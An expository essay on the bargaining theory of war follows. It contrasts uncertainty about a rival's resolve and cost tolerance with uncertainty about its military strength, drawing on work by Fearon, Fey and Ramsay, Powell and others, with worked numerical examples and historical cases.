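# Uncertainty about resolve and cost tolerance versus uncertainty about material power

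## Why rivals fight when both would gain from a settlement

The bargaining theory of war explains war as a failure to negotiate. Two states want the same thing, often a piece of territory, and can either fight over it or agree on a division. Because fighting kills people and destroys wealth, there should be some division that both prefer to war, and the theory is meant to explain why governments sometimes fail to reach it. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe this as a real change from the older view that a state went to war because the prize was worth fighting for. The bargaining view has since replaced the older one in widely used textbooks.

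Much of the theory concerns what rivals do not know about each other. A government may be uncertain about its adversary's material power because it has never seen the adversary's new weapons in use or read its war plans. Even if it knows the exact size of the adversary's army, it may be uncertain about the adversary's resolve, meaning how much loss that country would accept before giving way. Either kind of uncertainty can lead to a war that both sides would have done better to avoid, but the two do so in different ways, and an outsider would need different methods to reduce them.

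### The bargaining range

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces the idea of treating conflict as bargaining back at least to Thomas Schelling in 1960. The usual starting point is now a simple model from political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them, and that they can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, A wins with probability $p$ and takes everything, and B wins with probability $1 - p$ and takes everything. Each side also loses something by fighting, whoever wins. Call these losses $c_A$ and $c_B$, measured as shares of the value of the prize. On average, then, war gives A

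$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot 0 - c_A = p - c_A$$

and it gives B $(1 - p) - c_B$.

Let $x$ be the share A would get in a peaceful division, which leaves $1 - x$ for B. A prefers the division to war if $x > p - c_A$. B prefers it if $1 - x > 1 - p - c_B$, which rearranges to $x < p + c_B$. So both sides prefer peace at every $x$ between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$, an interval called the bargaining range. Its width is $c_A + c_B$, the two sides' combined cost of fighting. Since both costs are above zero, the range always exists.

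Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B. Those add up to 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 is the combined cost of the war. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 is better than war for both. For instance, a settlement could give A 0.6 instead of 0.5 and B 0.4 instead of 0.25.

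Where in the range they settle depends on their bargaining power. In an ultimatum game, one side makes a single offer and the other accepts it or fights. Fearon uses a similar game, in which A seizes a share and B either acquiesces or goes to war. If A knows all the numbers, it takes 0.75. This leaves B with a poor deal, but B acquiesces because it would do no better by fighting.

A change in power moves the range without making it any narrower. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.95, still a quarter of the prize wide. A would get more and the two would be no closer to fighting, which is why Lake and Wan can write that in this approach power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how probable war is. (This is for a balance that both sides know and expect to last.)

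The result needs three assumptions, none of which Fearon considers very strong. There must be a true probability that A would win, even if the two governments estimate it differently. Neither government can be fond of gambling, in the sense of preferring a coin toss for the whole prize to a certain half, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. The prize must also be divisible. Governments can usually get around this by paying each other or linking one issue to another, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. A throne seems harder to divide, and a quarrel over who should be king of Spain set off the Franco-Prussian War. Where governments cannot pay each other or link issues, Fearon suspects that domestic politics is more of an obstacle than the nature of the prize.

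### Power, cost and resolve

Material power is whatever determines the chance of winning: forces, weapons, economy, skill and plans. It enters the model only through $p$. It is also relative, so A's chance of winning can fall because B has improved.

The cost of war, $c$, needs a little more care because it is a ratio. Suppose A values a province at $V$ and would count its losses in a war as $K$, in the same units. War is then worth $pV - K$ to A. Dividing by $V$, to get back to a scale on which the prize is 1, gives

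$$p - \frac{K}{V}$$

so $c$ is simply $K/V$, the loss divided by the value of the stake. With losses of 10 and a province worth 100, $c$ is 0.1. If A came to value the province at 200, $c$ would fall to 0.05. If A still valued it at 100 but found a way to halve its losses, $c$ would also fall to 0.05. In the example above, the least that A would accept rises from 0.5 to 0.55 in both cases, and B could not tell from A's bargaining which of the two had happened. A high value on the stake and a low cost of fighting are, for this purpose, the same thing. Fearon makes the point from the other end: two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense, even if neither expects much damage.

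$K$ is also not a casualty count, because two governments might both expect ten thousand deaths and one might be much readier to bear them. Cost tolerance is how much loss a side will accept before giving up. Together with the value the side puts on the stake, it makes up resolve, the willingness to fight rather than concede. In the model, a resolved state is one with a low $c$.

Ordinary usage is looser than this. In a talk summarised in NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer called resolve the ability to stand firm while others back down, and stressed that nobody can observe it directly. That is a reasonable description of what people mean by the word, but standing firm is poor evidence of resolve by itself, because a strong state will stand firm too. In the example, A would accept an offer of 0.55. If its chance of winning rose to 0.7 and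 its attitude to losses stayed the same, it would refuse. An observer who saw only the refusal might well mistake A's greater military strength for resolve.

### How rational leaders miss the deal

If there is always a settlement that both sides would prefer to war, a war between sensible governments needs explaining. Fearon's main explanation combines private information, which one side knows about itself and the other does not, with an incentive to misrepresent it. He argues that neither is enough alone to explain war.

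The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Suppose A still believes that it would win with probability 0.6, but B puts A's chance at only 0.2. A will not accept less than 0.5, and B, which now values war at $1 - 0.2 - 0.15 = 0.65$, will not accept less than that. The two demands add up to 1.15, but there is only 1 to divide. With these costs, no settlement is possible if B puts A's chance below 0.35. In general, disagreement about power rules out a settlement only when the gap between the two estimates exceeds the combined costs of war.

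To explain why rational governments would disagree so much, Fearon borrows a principle from the game theorist John Harsanyi that two rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same estimate of it. By this strict standard, secrets are the only rational cause of disagreement, which rules out national pride and the difficulty of predicting a war. Governments do have military secrets. Even so, each side should realise that its own estimate is suspect, since the other knows things that it does not, and both could gain by sharing what they know.

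War can also occur when the two sides agree completely about power, a point on which Fearon disagrees with Blainey. Suppose A and B both know that A's chance of winning is 0.6, and A believes that B's cost of fighting is 0.15. A therefore demands 0.75 of the prize. If B's cost is really 0.05, B will let A have at most 0.65, so it fights. Both end up worse off than if they had split the prize at 0.6. A could have demanded less, but Powell describes this choice as a trade-off between risk and return, because a more generous offer is more likely to succeed but leaves less for the side that makes it. For a government that does not fear war too much, the best offer usually carries some risk of refusal. Fearon proves a version of this for a wide range of beliefs A might hold about B's costs, provided that A's own cost is small enough.

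A cannot find out what B would fight over just by asking, because B has an incentive to misrepresent its resolve. If A took less whenever B claimed to care a great deal, B would do best to make whatever claim led A to take the least, whether it was reluctant or determined to fight. A would therefore learn nothing from the claim. Fearon shows formally that if making a claim does not itself harm B, and A does not choose its demand at random, A will demand the same amount as it would have if B had said nothing, and the risk of war will be the same too. B can do better with a costly action, such as mobilising troops, but the actions that a less resolved state would not copy are often the ones that bring war closer.

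His main illustration is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. This was true but had little effect, because the Germans expected Russia to talk that way whether or not it meant it. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Berlin stood behind Austria, since Germany would otherwise have looked like the aggressor to its own Social Democrats and the British public. For the same reason he avoided asking London outright what it would do. The British foreign secretary, Grey, may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Austria and Germany would have found it hard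 to back down.

Fearon's example of uncertainty about power is the dispute between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew more about the quality of its own largely untested army than any European government except perhaps the British. Most historians of the war think that Japan would have accepted a compromise if Russia had offered a serious one. But Japan could not persuade Russia to compromise, because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining how it meant to win might have made the plan fail. Lake and Wan also use battle plans to illustrate this difficulty.

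Fearon is more tentative about hidden power than about hidden resolve as a cause of war. He concedes that nobody had yet worked out the theory of why states conceal their strength. If secrets about strength mattered much in crises, leaders who met with a firm refusal should sometimes have concluded that the other side was stronger than they had thought, and that their own chances were worse. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this, though leaders very commonly revised their view of an opponent's resolve. He takes this as a sign that disagreements about power may come more from the limits of human reasoning than from secrets.

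The other main cause of war in Fearon's account is that states cannot commit to a settlement when no higher authority can enforce it. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger, so its declining rival may prefer to fight now. Such a war can break out even when each side knows everything about the other.

Private information does not explain every war, and Powell thinks scholars have relied on it too heavily. In the simple model, a government that knew everything would always rather satisfy its adversary than fight. Britain in the 1930s does not fit this model. It made a series of concessions during years of deep uncertainty about Hitler's aims, but went to war after much of that uncertainty had gone, when its leaders had decided that they were not willing to give him what he wanted. Governments also always have secrets and reasons to lie about them, yet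 war is rare. Fearon accepts this, and Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Lake and Wan write that if rivals cannot see each other's private information, outside observers cannot see it either, so nobody can predict war in advance. That seems right for a secret that leaves no trace, but less clearly right if an observer with better methods could infer the secret from evidence that both governments already have.

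### One floor, two reasons

So far, power and resolve have had much the same effect. In the original example, A would accept nothing below 0.5, but B may have overrated A in either of two ways. A's army may be worse than B thought, so that A's chance of winning is 0.5 instead of 0.6 and its cost is still 0.1. Or the army may be as good as B thought but A minds the losses more, so that its chance is still 0.6 and its cost is 0.2. In both cases the least A will accept is 0.4, so an offer of 0.45, which B would have expected A to reject, would prevent war.

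Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011) found that uncertainty about the other side's costs may be relatively benign, while uncertainty about its strength, which makes the two sides' values for war interdependent, makes peace much harder to guarantee. This holds whichever bargaining procedure the two states use. The lowest offer A will accept is 0.4 whether B is unsure of A's army or of A's tolerance for losses, so B's ignorance of that number cannot by itself explain the difference.

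## What changes when the unknown is strength rather than cost

If B is readier to bear losses than A realises, war is worth more to B than A thinks, but its value to A is the same, because B's readiness does not affect A's chance of winning or A's own losses. This is a case of private values, where one side's hidden information affects only its own payoff from war. If instead B's army is better than A realises, war is again worth more to B than A thinks, but it is also worth less to A than A thinks, because A will win less often than it expects. This is a case of interdependent values, where one side's hidden information also affects the other's payoff.

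Fey and Ramsay give the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 as an example of interdependent values. The war of 1967 had left little doubt that Israel would defend itself if attacked, but Egypt and Syria did not know how well the Israeli army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. Syria's leaders thought that their military build-up had put them in a strong position to retake the Golan Heights. Better information about the Israeli army might have changed their minds about what a war was worth to Syria.

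### One ultimatum, two secrets

We can see how this affects bargaining by solving the ultimatum game, in which A demands a share $x$, once with cost unknown and once with strength unknown.

In an example where the unknown is B's cost of war, both sides know that A would win with probability 0.6 and that war would cost A 0.1. B knows its own cost, but A knows only that it lies between 0 and 0.3 and considers every value in that range equally likely.

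B gets $1 - x$ if it accepts and $0.4 - c_B$ if it fights, so it fights when $c_B < x - 0.6$. A can demand 0.6 in complete safety, since even a B that would lose nothing by fighting could not get more than 0.4 from a war. If A demands more than this, up to 0.9, B fights with probability $(x - 0.6)/0.3$. A then gets $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. If B accepts, A gets $x$. A's average payoff is therefore

$$\frac{0.9 - x}{0.3} \cdot x + \frac{x - 0.6}{0.3} \cdot 0.5 = \frac{1.4x - x^2 - 0.3}{0.3}$$

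The top line has slope $1.4 - 2x$, so the payoff is highest at $x = 0.7$. A demands 0.7 and B fights if its cost is below 0.1, so the probability of war is 1/3. A's expected payoff is 0.633, compared with the 0.6 it could have had for certain.

Now suppose that the unknown is strength. Both sides know that war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15, but only B knows $p$, A's chance of winning. A knows only that $p$ lies between 0.45 and 0.75, and again considers every value in that range equally likely. William Reed studied a game of this form in *Information, Power, and War* (2003).

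B gets $1 - p - 0.15 = 0.85 - p$ from war, so it fights when $p < x - 0.15$. The highest safe demand is again 0.6, and B again refuses a higher one with probability $(x - 0.6)/0.3$. In both games, the least B will accept is equally likely to be any value between 0.1 and 0.4, so any given demand is as likely to be refused in one game as in the other.

But refusal now leaves A with a different payoff. B fights only if $p$ is between 0.45 and $x - 0.15$. The average of those two numbers is $x/2 + 0.15$, so a war is worth $x/2 + 0.05$ to A after its own cost of 0.1. A's average payoff is

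$$\frac{0.9 - x}{0.3} \cdot x + \frac{x - 0.6}{0.3} \left(\frac{x}{2} + 0.05\right) = \frac{0.65x - \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 0.03}{0.3}$$

This is highest at $x = 0.65$. B fights if A's chance of winning is below 0.5, which happens with probability 1/6. So the risk of war is half what it was when A did not know B's cost.

A is more cautious because a refusal lowers its estimate of its own chance of winning. Before making its demand, A values war at 0.5. If B refuses a demand of 0.65, A can infer that its chance of winning is at most 0.5, and the average value it places on war falls to 0.375. When cost was the unknown, A learned from a refusal that B was resolved, but still valued war at 0.5.

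With different numbers, unknown strength is the more dangerous of the two. Suppose that war costs each side only 0.05 and $p$ still lies between 0.45 and 0.75. A now demands 0.7, B fights whenever $p$ is below 0.65, and the probability of war is 2/3. In the game with unknown cost, the risk stays below a half however small A's own cost is, as long as B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.3. (If A's cost is 0.05, for example, A demands 0.725 and the risk is 5/12.)

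The two cases differ because A loses different amounts when a slightly higher demand pushes one more type of B into war. When B's strength is unknown, this loss always equals the two sides' combined cost of fighting, so A has little reason to limit its demand when that cost is low. When B's cost is unknown, the loss grows as A demands more, because the settlement A gives up gets better while the value of war to A stays the same. Within this one procedure, then, neither kind of uncertainty is always worse.

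### What any bargaining procedure could achieve

Both answers depend on A making one offer and being unable to change it. In a real crisis, either side may make proposals, a mediator may step in, and a state may attack after its offer has failed or even after the other side has accepted it. Small changes to such rules can overturn a result. Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (2008), changed the timing of a game in which the two sides take turns making offers, and found that rational states could then settle without any risk of war.

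Fey and Ramsay therefore asked what any bargaining procedure could achieve. They used the revelation principle, a result the economist Roger Myerson had published in 1979. In principle, a neutral clerk could replace any negotiation in which each government follows its best strategy given what the other is doing. Each government would privately tell the clerk which type it is. The clerk would look up what those two types would have done in the original negotiation, including any bluffing, and put the result into effect. A government that lied to the clerk would get the result of behaving like some other type. It could have behaved like that type in the original negotiation but did not think it worthwhile, so it has no reason to lie now.

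Any outcome of a negotiation is therefore also the outcome of some arrangement in which both sides tell the truth, so it is enough to examine truthful arrangements rather than every possible negotiation. If none of them can guarantee peace, no negotiation can either.

Their example is a small crisis. One state issues a challenge, the other gives in or resists, and if it resists, the challenger backs down or fights. Each state has either a high or a low cost of war. Suppose that both types of challenger issue the challenge, that the second state resists only if its cost is low, and that the challenger then fights only if its own cost is low. The clerk would declare war if both states reported a low cost. If only the second state did, the challenger would back down, and if the second state reported a high cost, the second state would give in. A high-cost challenger has no reason to report a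 low cost, because the only effect would be to replace a retreat with a war against a low-cost opponent, and it prefers the retreat.

Fey and Ramsay add one substantive condition, that agreements are voluntary, so no state has to accept terms worse than what it expects from war, given what it has learned from the bargaining. They also assume that each side's private information affects its payoff only if there is a war, because after a peaceful settlement a province is worth the same to a government however strong its army is.

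#### When cost is the unknown

Suppose both sides know $p$ but each keeps its own cost of war secret. In any procedure, a state with a lower cost is at least as likely to fight as it would be with a higher cost, and on average it does at least as well. This is why more resolved states fight more in models of crises as different as exchanges of offers and contests in which each side waits for the other to give way. Jeffrey Banks had proved similar results in *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games* (1990) for crises in which only one side has a secret. In Banks's setting, a stronger state also gets peaceful terms at least as good as a weaker one would, but this does not generally hold when both sides have secrets.

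There is also always a procedure that keeps the peace. An arbitrator could propose that A take $p$ and B take $1 - p$. In the example, this gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. A would get 0.5 from war and B at most 0.4, so neither gains by fighting, and the arbitrator does not need to know their costs.

The drawback is that a state then gains nothing from being resolved. If a procedure that never leads to war gave a resolved B more than a reluctant B, the reluctant one would act as if it were resolved, because the danger of war that normally deters such a bluff would be absent. So every type of B must expect the same settlement. Fey and Ramsay prove that, if costs might be as low as zero, each type of A must expect exactly $p$ and each type of B exactly $1 - p$. A government can therefore gain from its resolve only by risking war. Conversely, if there is some chance of war, some types of a state must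 expect to do better than others.

Leventoğlu and Tarar had conjectured that, if both sides in their game had secret costs drawn from a continuous range, a peaceful agreement would probably give the sides $p$ and $1 - p$, perhaps after some delay. Fey and Ramsay used their characterisation to confirm this division without solving the game, and to rule out the delay. If the possible costs go down to zero, the two sides' expected payoffs must add up to the whole prize, which is impossible if delay wastes any of it.

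#### When strength is the unknown

Some of these results still hold when both sides know the costs but each side alone knows its own strength. A stronger type never does worse than a weaker type of the same state. The weakest types never fight, the strongest always do, and those in the middle sometimes do, although any of these groups may be empty in a particular crisis. A procedure that always avoids war must again give every type of a state the same expected settlement.

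This limits what governments can learn from each other's statements. In 1998 Alastair Smith modelled a leader who announces that his country will defend a smaller ally, and showed that an aggressor can learn something from the announcement only if there is some chance of war. Fey and Ramsay get this directly from their own result. If there were no chance of war, every type of leader would have to do equally well. But if the announcements revealed which leaders were less competent, voters would remove them, and those leaders would do worse than the others.

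When the unknown is strength, a peaceful procedure is no longer guaranteed to exist. In the example, A and B could lose a combined 0.25 by fighting. A peaceful settlement must be the same for every type of B, so A learns nothing from the terms about its chance of winning. A still estimates that chance at 0.6 and needs at least 0.5. The strongest type of B knows that A would win with probability only 0.45, so it needs at least $1 - 0.45 - 0.15 = 0.4$. Together they need 0.9, so any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6 will keep the peace.

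Now suppose that war would cost each side only 0.05. A needs at least 0.55 and the strongest type of B needs at least 0.5. Together they need 1.05, so no single division will satisfy both. Offering more to a strong B than to a weak one would not help, because the weak one would claim to be strong. With these costs, every bargaining procedure carries some risk of war, no matter who makes the offers or how long the two sides talk.

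The dividing line is a critical value of the combined costs, $\bar{c}$. To find it, take the chance of winning that the strongest type of A expects to have, and subtract the chance that the strongest type of B expects A to have. Here A has only one type, which expects 0.6, and the strongest B expects 0.45, so

$$\bar{c} = 0.6 - 0.45 = 0.15$$

Some procedure can guarantee peace if and only if the combined cost, $c_A + c_B$, is at least $\bar{c}$. Such a procedure exists when the combined cost is 0.25 but not when it is 0.10.

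Unknown costs cannot produce this problem because both sides use the same $p$. A never needs more than $p$ and B never needs more than $1 - p$, so together they never need more than the whole prize. When strength is unknown, the most confident type of each side uses its own estimate of $p$, and both estimates can be reasonable given what each side knows.

An outsider could make up the shortfall by paying the two sides to settle. In the low-cost example, this would take 0.05 of the value of the prize. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a very powerful state could keep the peace between others in this way if it were willing to pay. They add that when the costs of war are low for both sides, the payment needed can sometimes approach the value of the whole prize.

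### Why a peaceful procedure may go unused

The theorems are about whether anyone could design a procedure that always prevents war, and the governments involved may not want to use one. The theorems therefore do not show that wars over unknown resolve are rare, or that unknown strength usually causes war.

Reed's game illustrates this. If $p$ is equally likely to be anywhere between $a$ and $b$, some procedure can guarantee peace once the combined costs reach $(b - a)/2$. In the ultimatum game, however, A makes a safe offer only once they reach $b - a$. In the example, these thresholds are 0.15 and 0.30. The combined cost of 0.25 falls between them, so the ultimatum game had a one-in-six chance of war even though a peaceful procedure was available.

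A would not choose that procedure. It can get at most 0.6 from any settlement that always keeps the peace, but it gets 0.604 on average by demanding 0.65. For a gain of less than half a percent of the prize, A accepts a one-in-six chance of war, and B loses about ten times as much as A gains. When the unknown is cost, A gains more by gambling, getting 0.633 instead of 0.6, but runs a higher risk of war. A neutral arbitrator might well prefer the safe division in both cases.

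Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, generalise the point to crises in which only one side has private information. They find that a wide range of procedures, including long exchanges of offers, always produce a result that a single take-it-or-leave-it offer could also have produced. Weaker types all accept the same terms, and stronger types fight. A state that was able to choose the procedure could therefore do no better than to issue an ultimatum.

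Fey and Kenkel also found that real crises with an ultimatum were not significantly more likely to end in war than those without one. They had expected this, because states that choose among the best bargaining methods should run the same risk of war whichever one they choose. The finding is fairly weak support for their argument, though, because noisy data could easily produce the same result.

Fey and Ramsay assume that the two sides' types are independent, so a government learns nothing about its rival's army by looking at its own. This assumption is doubtful for rivals that have spent years copying each other's weapons. Fey and Ramsay also treat the two unknowns separately and leave for later work the case of a state that hides both its strength and its costs, which is probably the most common one.

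The simple model also treats war as a fight to the finish, but many wars end when one side is no longer willing to fight. In such a war, B's tolerance for losses would affect A's chance of getting what it wants, so B's private information about its resolve would also be information about what war is worth to A. The distinction between private and interdependent values is therefore likely to be less clear in practice than in the model.

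### Can both sides rationally expect too much?

Blainey blamed wars on disagreement about relative strength. When that disagreement leads each side to expect more from fighting than from a settlement, political scientists call it mutual optimism.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), argued that mutual optimism could not lead rational governments to war. They begin with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own number. If both then agree to bet, the one with the higher number wins 1 from the other, nobody wins if they tie, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

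Alice and Bob never bet, however good their own numbers are. Suppose each plans to bet on a 4 or higher, expecting to have the better number more often than not. If Bob agrees to bet, he must have at least a 4, so Alice's 4 can tie at best and she should decline. Bob reasons the same way, which leaves only a 5 or a 6 worth betting on. A 5 can then only tie with another 5 or lose to a 6, so they should decline with a 5 too. If both have a 6, they tie and pay the fee for nothing.

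Fey and Ramsay prove the same for war under three conditions. Both sides must start from the same beliefs and differ only because of what each has learned in private. When war is about to happen, it must be obvious to both. And each side must be able to choose a settlement instead, on terms that do not depend on which side chose it.

The proof adds up what the two sides expect. Consider all the situations in which they would fight. Across these situations, A's average chance of winning must be at least as large as its average settlement plus its cost of war, and the same goes for B:

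$$\bar{p}_A + \bar{p}_B \geq \bar{r}_A + \bar{r}_B + c_A + c_B$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average chance of winning, $\bar{r}$ is the average settlement and $c$ is each side's average cost. The chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the settlements, which leaves $1 \geq 1 + c_A + c_B$. This is impossible if war costs anything.

The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore unwelcome news or fail to draw the right conclusion when an expected warning does not arrive. It can fail if they make worse mistakes, such as ruling out the situation they are actually in. Fey and Ramsay imagine a hot line between two governments that both know they are about to fight. At least one of them should want to call the other with an offer that would prevent the war. Fey and Ramsay suggest that historians should look again at accounts of German optimism in 1914, since Moltke, the chief of the general staff,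 seems to have been less optimistic than afraid of how strong Russia would be in a year or two.

Slantchev and Tarar (2010), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that the result comes from two unreasonable assumptions and has nothing to do with optimism. One is that either side can impose peace on the other. Suppose war is worth 1/4 to each side and the available settlement gives 4/5 to A and 1/5 to B. B would rather fight, but in this model A can prevent war by choosing to negotiate, and B cannot refuse. The model therefore rules out war here even though neither side is uncertain about anything. Slantchev and Tarar remark that if peace worked like this, Saddam Hussein could have stopped the invasion of Iraq by declining to fight.

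The other assumption is that standing firm never improves the terms. Slantchev and Tarar show that even a tiny reward for standing firm can make war possible again. A government that thinks its rival will probably give way will then hold out for the reward, and will sometimes be wrong about its rival.

They think the ordinary ultimatum game already explains how mutual optimism leads to war. Suppose that B is either strong, so that A would win with probability 0.45, or weak, so that A would win with probability 0.75, and keep the costs at 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B. Either type of B will accept a demand of 0.6, but only a weak B will accept 0.9. A does better with the larger demand if it thinks the chance of a strong B is below about 0.55. War breaks out only if both sides are optimistic, because A must be optimistic enough to make the larger demand and B must be strong enough to refuse it.

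Fey and Ramsay's answer to this kind of example is that B's refusal shows A that B is strong, so the two sides are no longer both optimistic when the war starts. On their view, A would then like to make a better offer and is at war only because the rules of the game do not let it.

Slantchev and Tarar's reply on this point is the most convincing part of their paper. They argue that a refusal is informative only because it might lead to war. If B could always count on A to follow a refusal with a generous offer, even a weak B would refuse the first offer and wait. A would then learn nothing about B's strength from a refusal, so it would stay optimistic and have no reason to make the generous offer.

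They also show that A can remain optimistic after a refusal if B has more than two types. Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and B's chance of winning is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is the strongest type and a 33% chance that it is the middle type. A does best to start with an offer that only the weakest type would accept. If B refuses, A raises its estimate that B is the strongest type to 47%, but still prefers to offer just enough for the middle type rather than enough to guarantee peace.

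Fey and Ramsay partly disagree with Slantchev and Tarar about what the phrase means. Fey and Ramsay require both sides to still be optimistic when the war begins, while Slantchev and Tarar require only that optimism led them to take the risks that ended in war. Slantchev and Tarar seem to be right about how crises work, since a state that wants to fight does not normally need its victim's permission. Four years later, in their work on bargaining procedures, Fey and Ramsay themselves assumed that either side could reject a settlement and use force, and described this as a natural consequence of there being no authority above states.

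The dice game correctly implies that, when strength is hidden, a government that finds its rival willing to fight should reconsider its own chances of winning. A did this in the ultimatum game when it lowered the value it put on war from 0.5 to 0.375. However, Fearon knew of no clear case of this reasoning in a real crisis.

### Disagreement without secrets

A third possibility is that the two sides disagree about strength even though neither is hiding anything. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped the assumption that rivals start from the same beliefs and showed that war can result. Two general staffs might have the same figures for each other's tanks, aircraft and trained men but forecast different outcomes, because one thinks armour decides wars and the other thinks morale does.

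Harsanyi's principle, that the same information should lead to the same estimate, excludes this by definition. Fey and Ramsay do not exclude it, but they object that nothing explains why the starting beliefs differ. They prove that any model with differing starting beliefs is equivalent to one in which the two sides start from the same beliefs and at least one of them handles information badly. Formally, the choice between the two kinds of model is therefore largely a matter of taste.

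If the two sides disagree about their chances because each has secrets, each should treat the other's confidence as evidence and move its own estimate towards the other's. If they disagree because they have different theories of how wars go, each will think the other's confidence is mistaken. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts A's chance at 0.2, and that they disagree over theory. The two governments could open all their files to each other and still be unable to settle. They would need evidence that both accepted as a test, such as the results of the first battles.

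## How offers and battles reveal each unknown

Few real wars are the fight to the finish that the simple model assumes. Wagner (2000) pointed out in *Bargaining and War* that nearly all wars end because the two sides agree to stop, even though they could go on fighting. Explaining a war therefore requires explaining why the two sides had to fight before they could agree. Wagner concluded that war is part of bargaining rather than an alternative to it.

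During a war, each side can learn about its opponent from the offers the opponent makes and refuses, and from how battles go. How much battles add to what offers reveal depends on whether the unknown is the opponent's strength or its cost tolerance.

### Rising offers

Robert Powell compared the two kinds of uncertainty in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004). In his game, A does not know what type of opponent B is. In each round, A offers B a share of the prize, and B can accept, refuse or attack. If B only refuses, A decides whether to attack. A battle imposes costs on both sides and may cause either of them to collapse. If only one collapses, the other takes the whole prize. Otherwise a new round begins with a new offer and the same risks of collapse.

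Suppose A has a 10% risk of collapse in each battle, while B's risk is 10% if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. Each battle costs each side 0.01 of the prize. Fighting to the finish is worth about 0.44 to a strong B and 0.18 to a weak one. A could end the war at once by offering 0.45, which both types would accept. It could also offer 0.37 first and raise the offer to 0.45 only if B refuses and neither side collapses in the next battle.

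A weak B that refuses 0.37 must survive a battle to get the better offer. That gamble is worth only about 0.36 to it, so it accepts 0.37. The same gamble is worth about 0.45 to a strong B, so it fights one battle and then settles. A does better by offering 0.37 first than by offering 0.45 at once if A thinks the chance that B is weak is more than about one in five.

In Powell's equilibrium, A screens B by making a series of increasingly generous offers, and the types of B that would do worst in a war accept first. Screening works for either unknown. The same two offers also sort B by cost when A knows that B is strong but not whether each battle costs B 0.01 or 0.1. If the cost is 0.1, B would get about 0.36 by holding out for the second offer, so it accepts the first offer of 0.37. If the cost is 0.01, B refuses the first offer.

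### What survival adds

Wagner thought that fighting reveals information that bargaining alone does not, and that this information is in some ways more reliable, because a weak government can fake strength by refusing an offer but not by winning battles. Powell's analysis qualifies this by showing that when strength is the unknown, A learns from B's choices and from the battlefield at the same time.

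To see how the two combine, let $O$ be the odds that B is strong rather than weak, as A judges them. If B refuses an offer and both sides survive the battle that follows, the new odds are

$$O' = O \times \frac{r_s}{r_w} \times \frac{1 - k_s}{1 - k_w}$$

where $r_s$ and $r_w$ are the probabilities that a strong and a weak B would refuse the offer, and $k_s$ and $k_w$ are their risks of collapse in a battle. (This assumes that A's own risk of collapse is the same against both.)

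Suppose that a weak B copies a strong one perfectly, so that $r_s = r_w$ and A learns nothing from B's refusals. A still learns from B's survival. If the risk of collapse in each battle is 10% for a strong B and 30% for a weak one, each battle that B survives multiplies the odds that it is strong by 0.9/0.7. Three battles multiply them by $(0.9/0.7)^3$, or about 2.1, so if A began by thinking the two types equally likely, it now puts the chance of a strong B at 68%.

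A learns slowly from battles. It would need 12 of them to become 95% sure, and even a strong B has only a 28% chance of lasting that long. A would learn more from B refusing one offer that a weak B would certainly have accepted than from all 12 battles.

If cost is the unknown, every type of B has the same risk of collapse, so the last fraction in the formula is exactly 1 however many battles B survives. A can still learn about B's cost from B's decision to keep fighting, but a reluctant B can make the same choice for as long as it is willing to bear the cost. Wagner's point about manipulation therefore applies to strength but not to cost.

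### Settling before the first battle

Powell also asked what happens if A can make several offers before the next battle. If B's cost is the unknown and A can make offers fast enough, the two sides settle before any battle. If B's strength is the unknown, some chance of a battle remains however fast A makes its offers.

Suppose that the most resolved type of B would fight rather than accept less than 0.5. A offers 0.45 and, if B refuses, raises the offer to 0.5 before any fighting starts. While B waits, it has to keep its army mobilised, which reduces its payoff by 0.06 if it is reluctant and by 0.01 if it is resolved. A reluctant B would get 0.44 by waiting, so it accepts 0.45. A resolved B would get 0.49, so it waits. A therefore learns B's type from its response to the first offer, without a battle.

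If the unknown is strength, there is no reason for waiting to lower a weak B's payoff more than a strong one's. Suppose it lowers both by 0.03, so that each would get 0.47 by waiting. Both types then refuse 0.45, and both would have accepted 0.48. Strong and weak types differ only in how they would do in a battle, so A cannot tell them apart by making offers before a battle. It has to offer enough for the strongest type or take some risk of war.

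*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) proves a simple version of this. A does not know its chance of winning and makes two offers to B, and neither side loses anything by waiting between them. Every type of B refuses the first offer. A's second offer and the risk of war are the same as in an ordinary ultimatum game.

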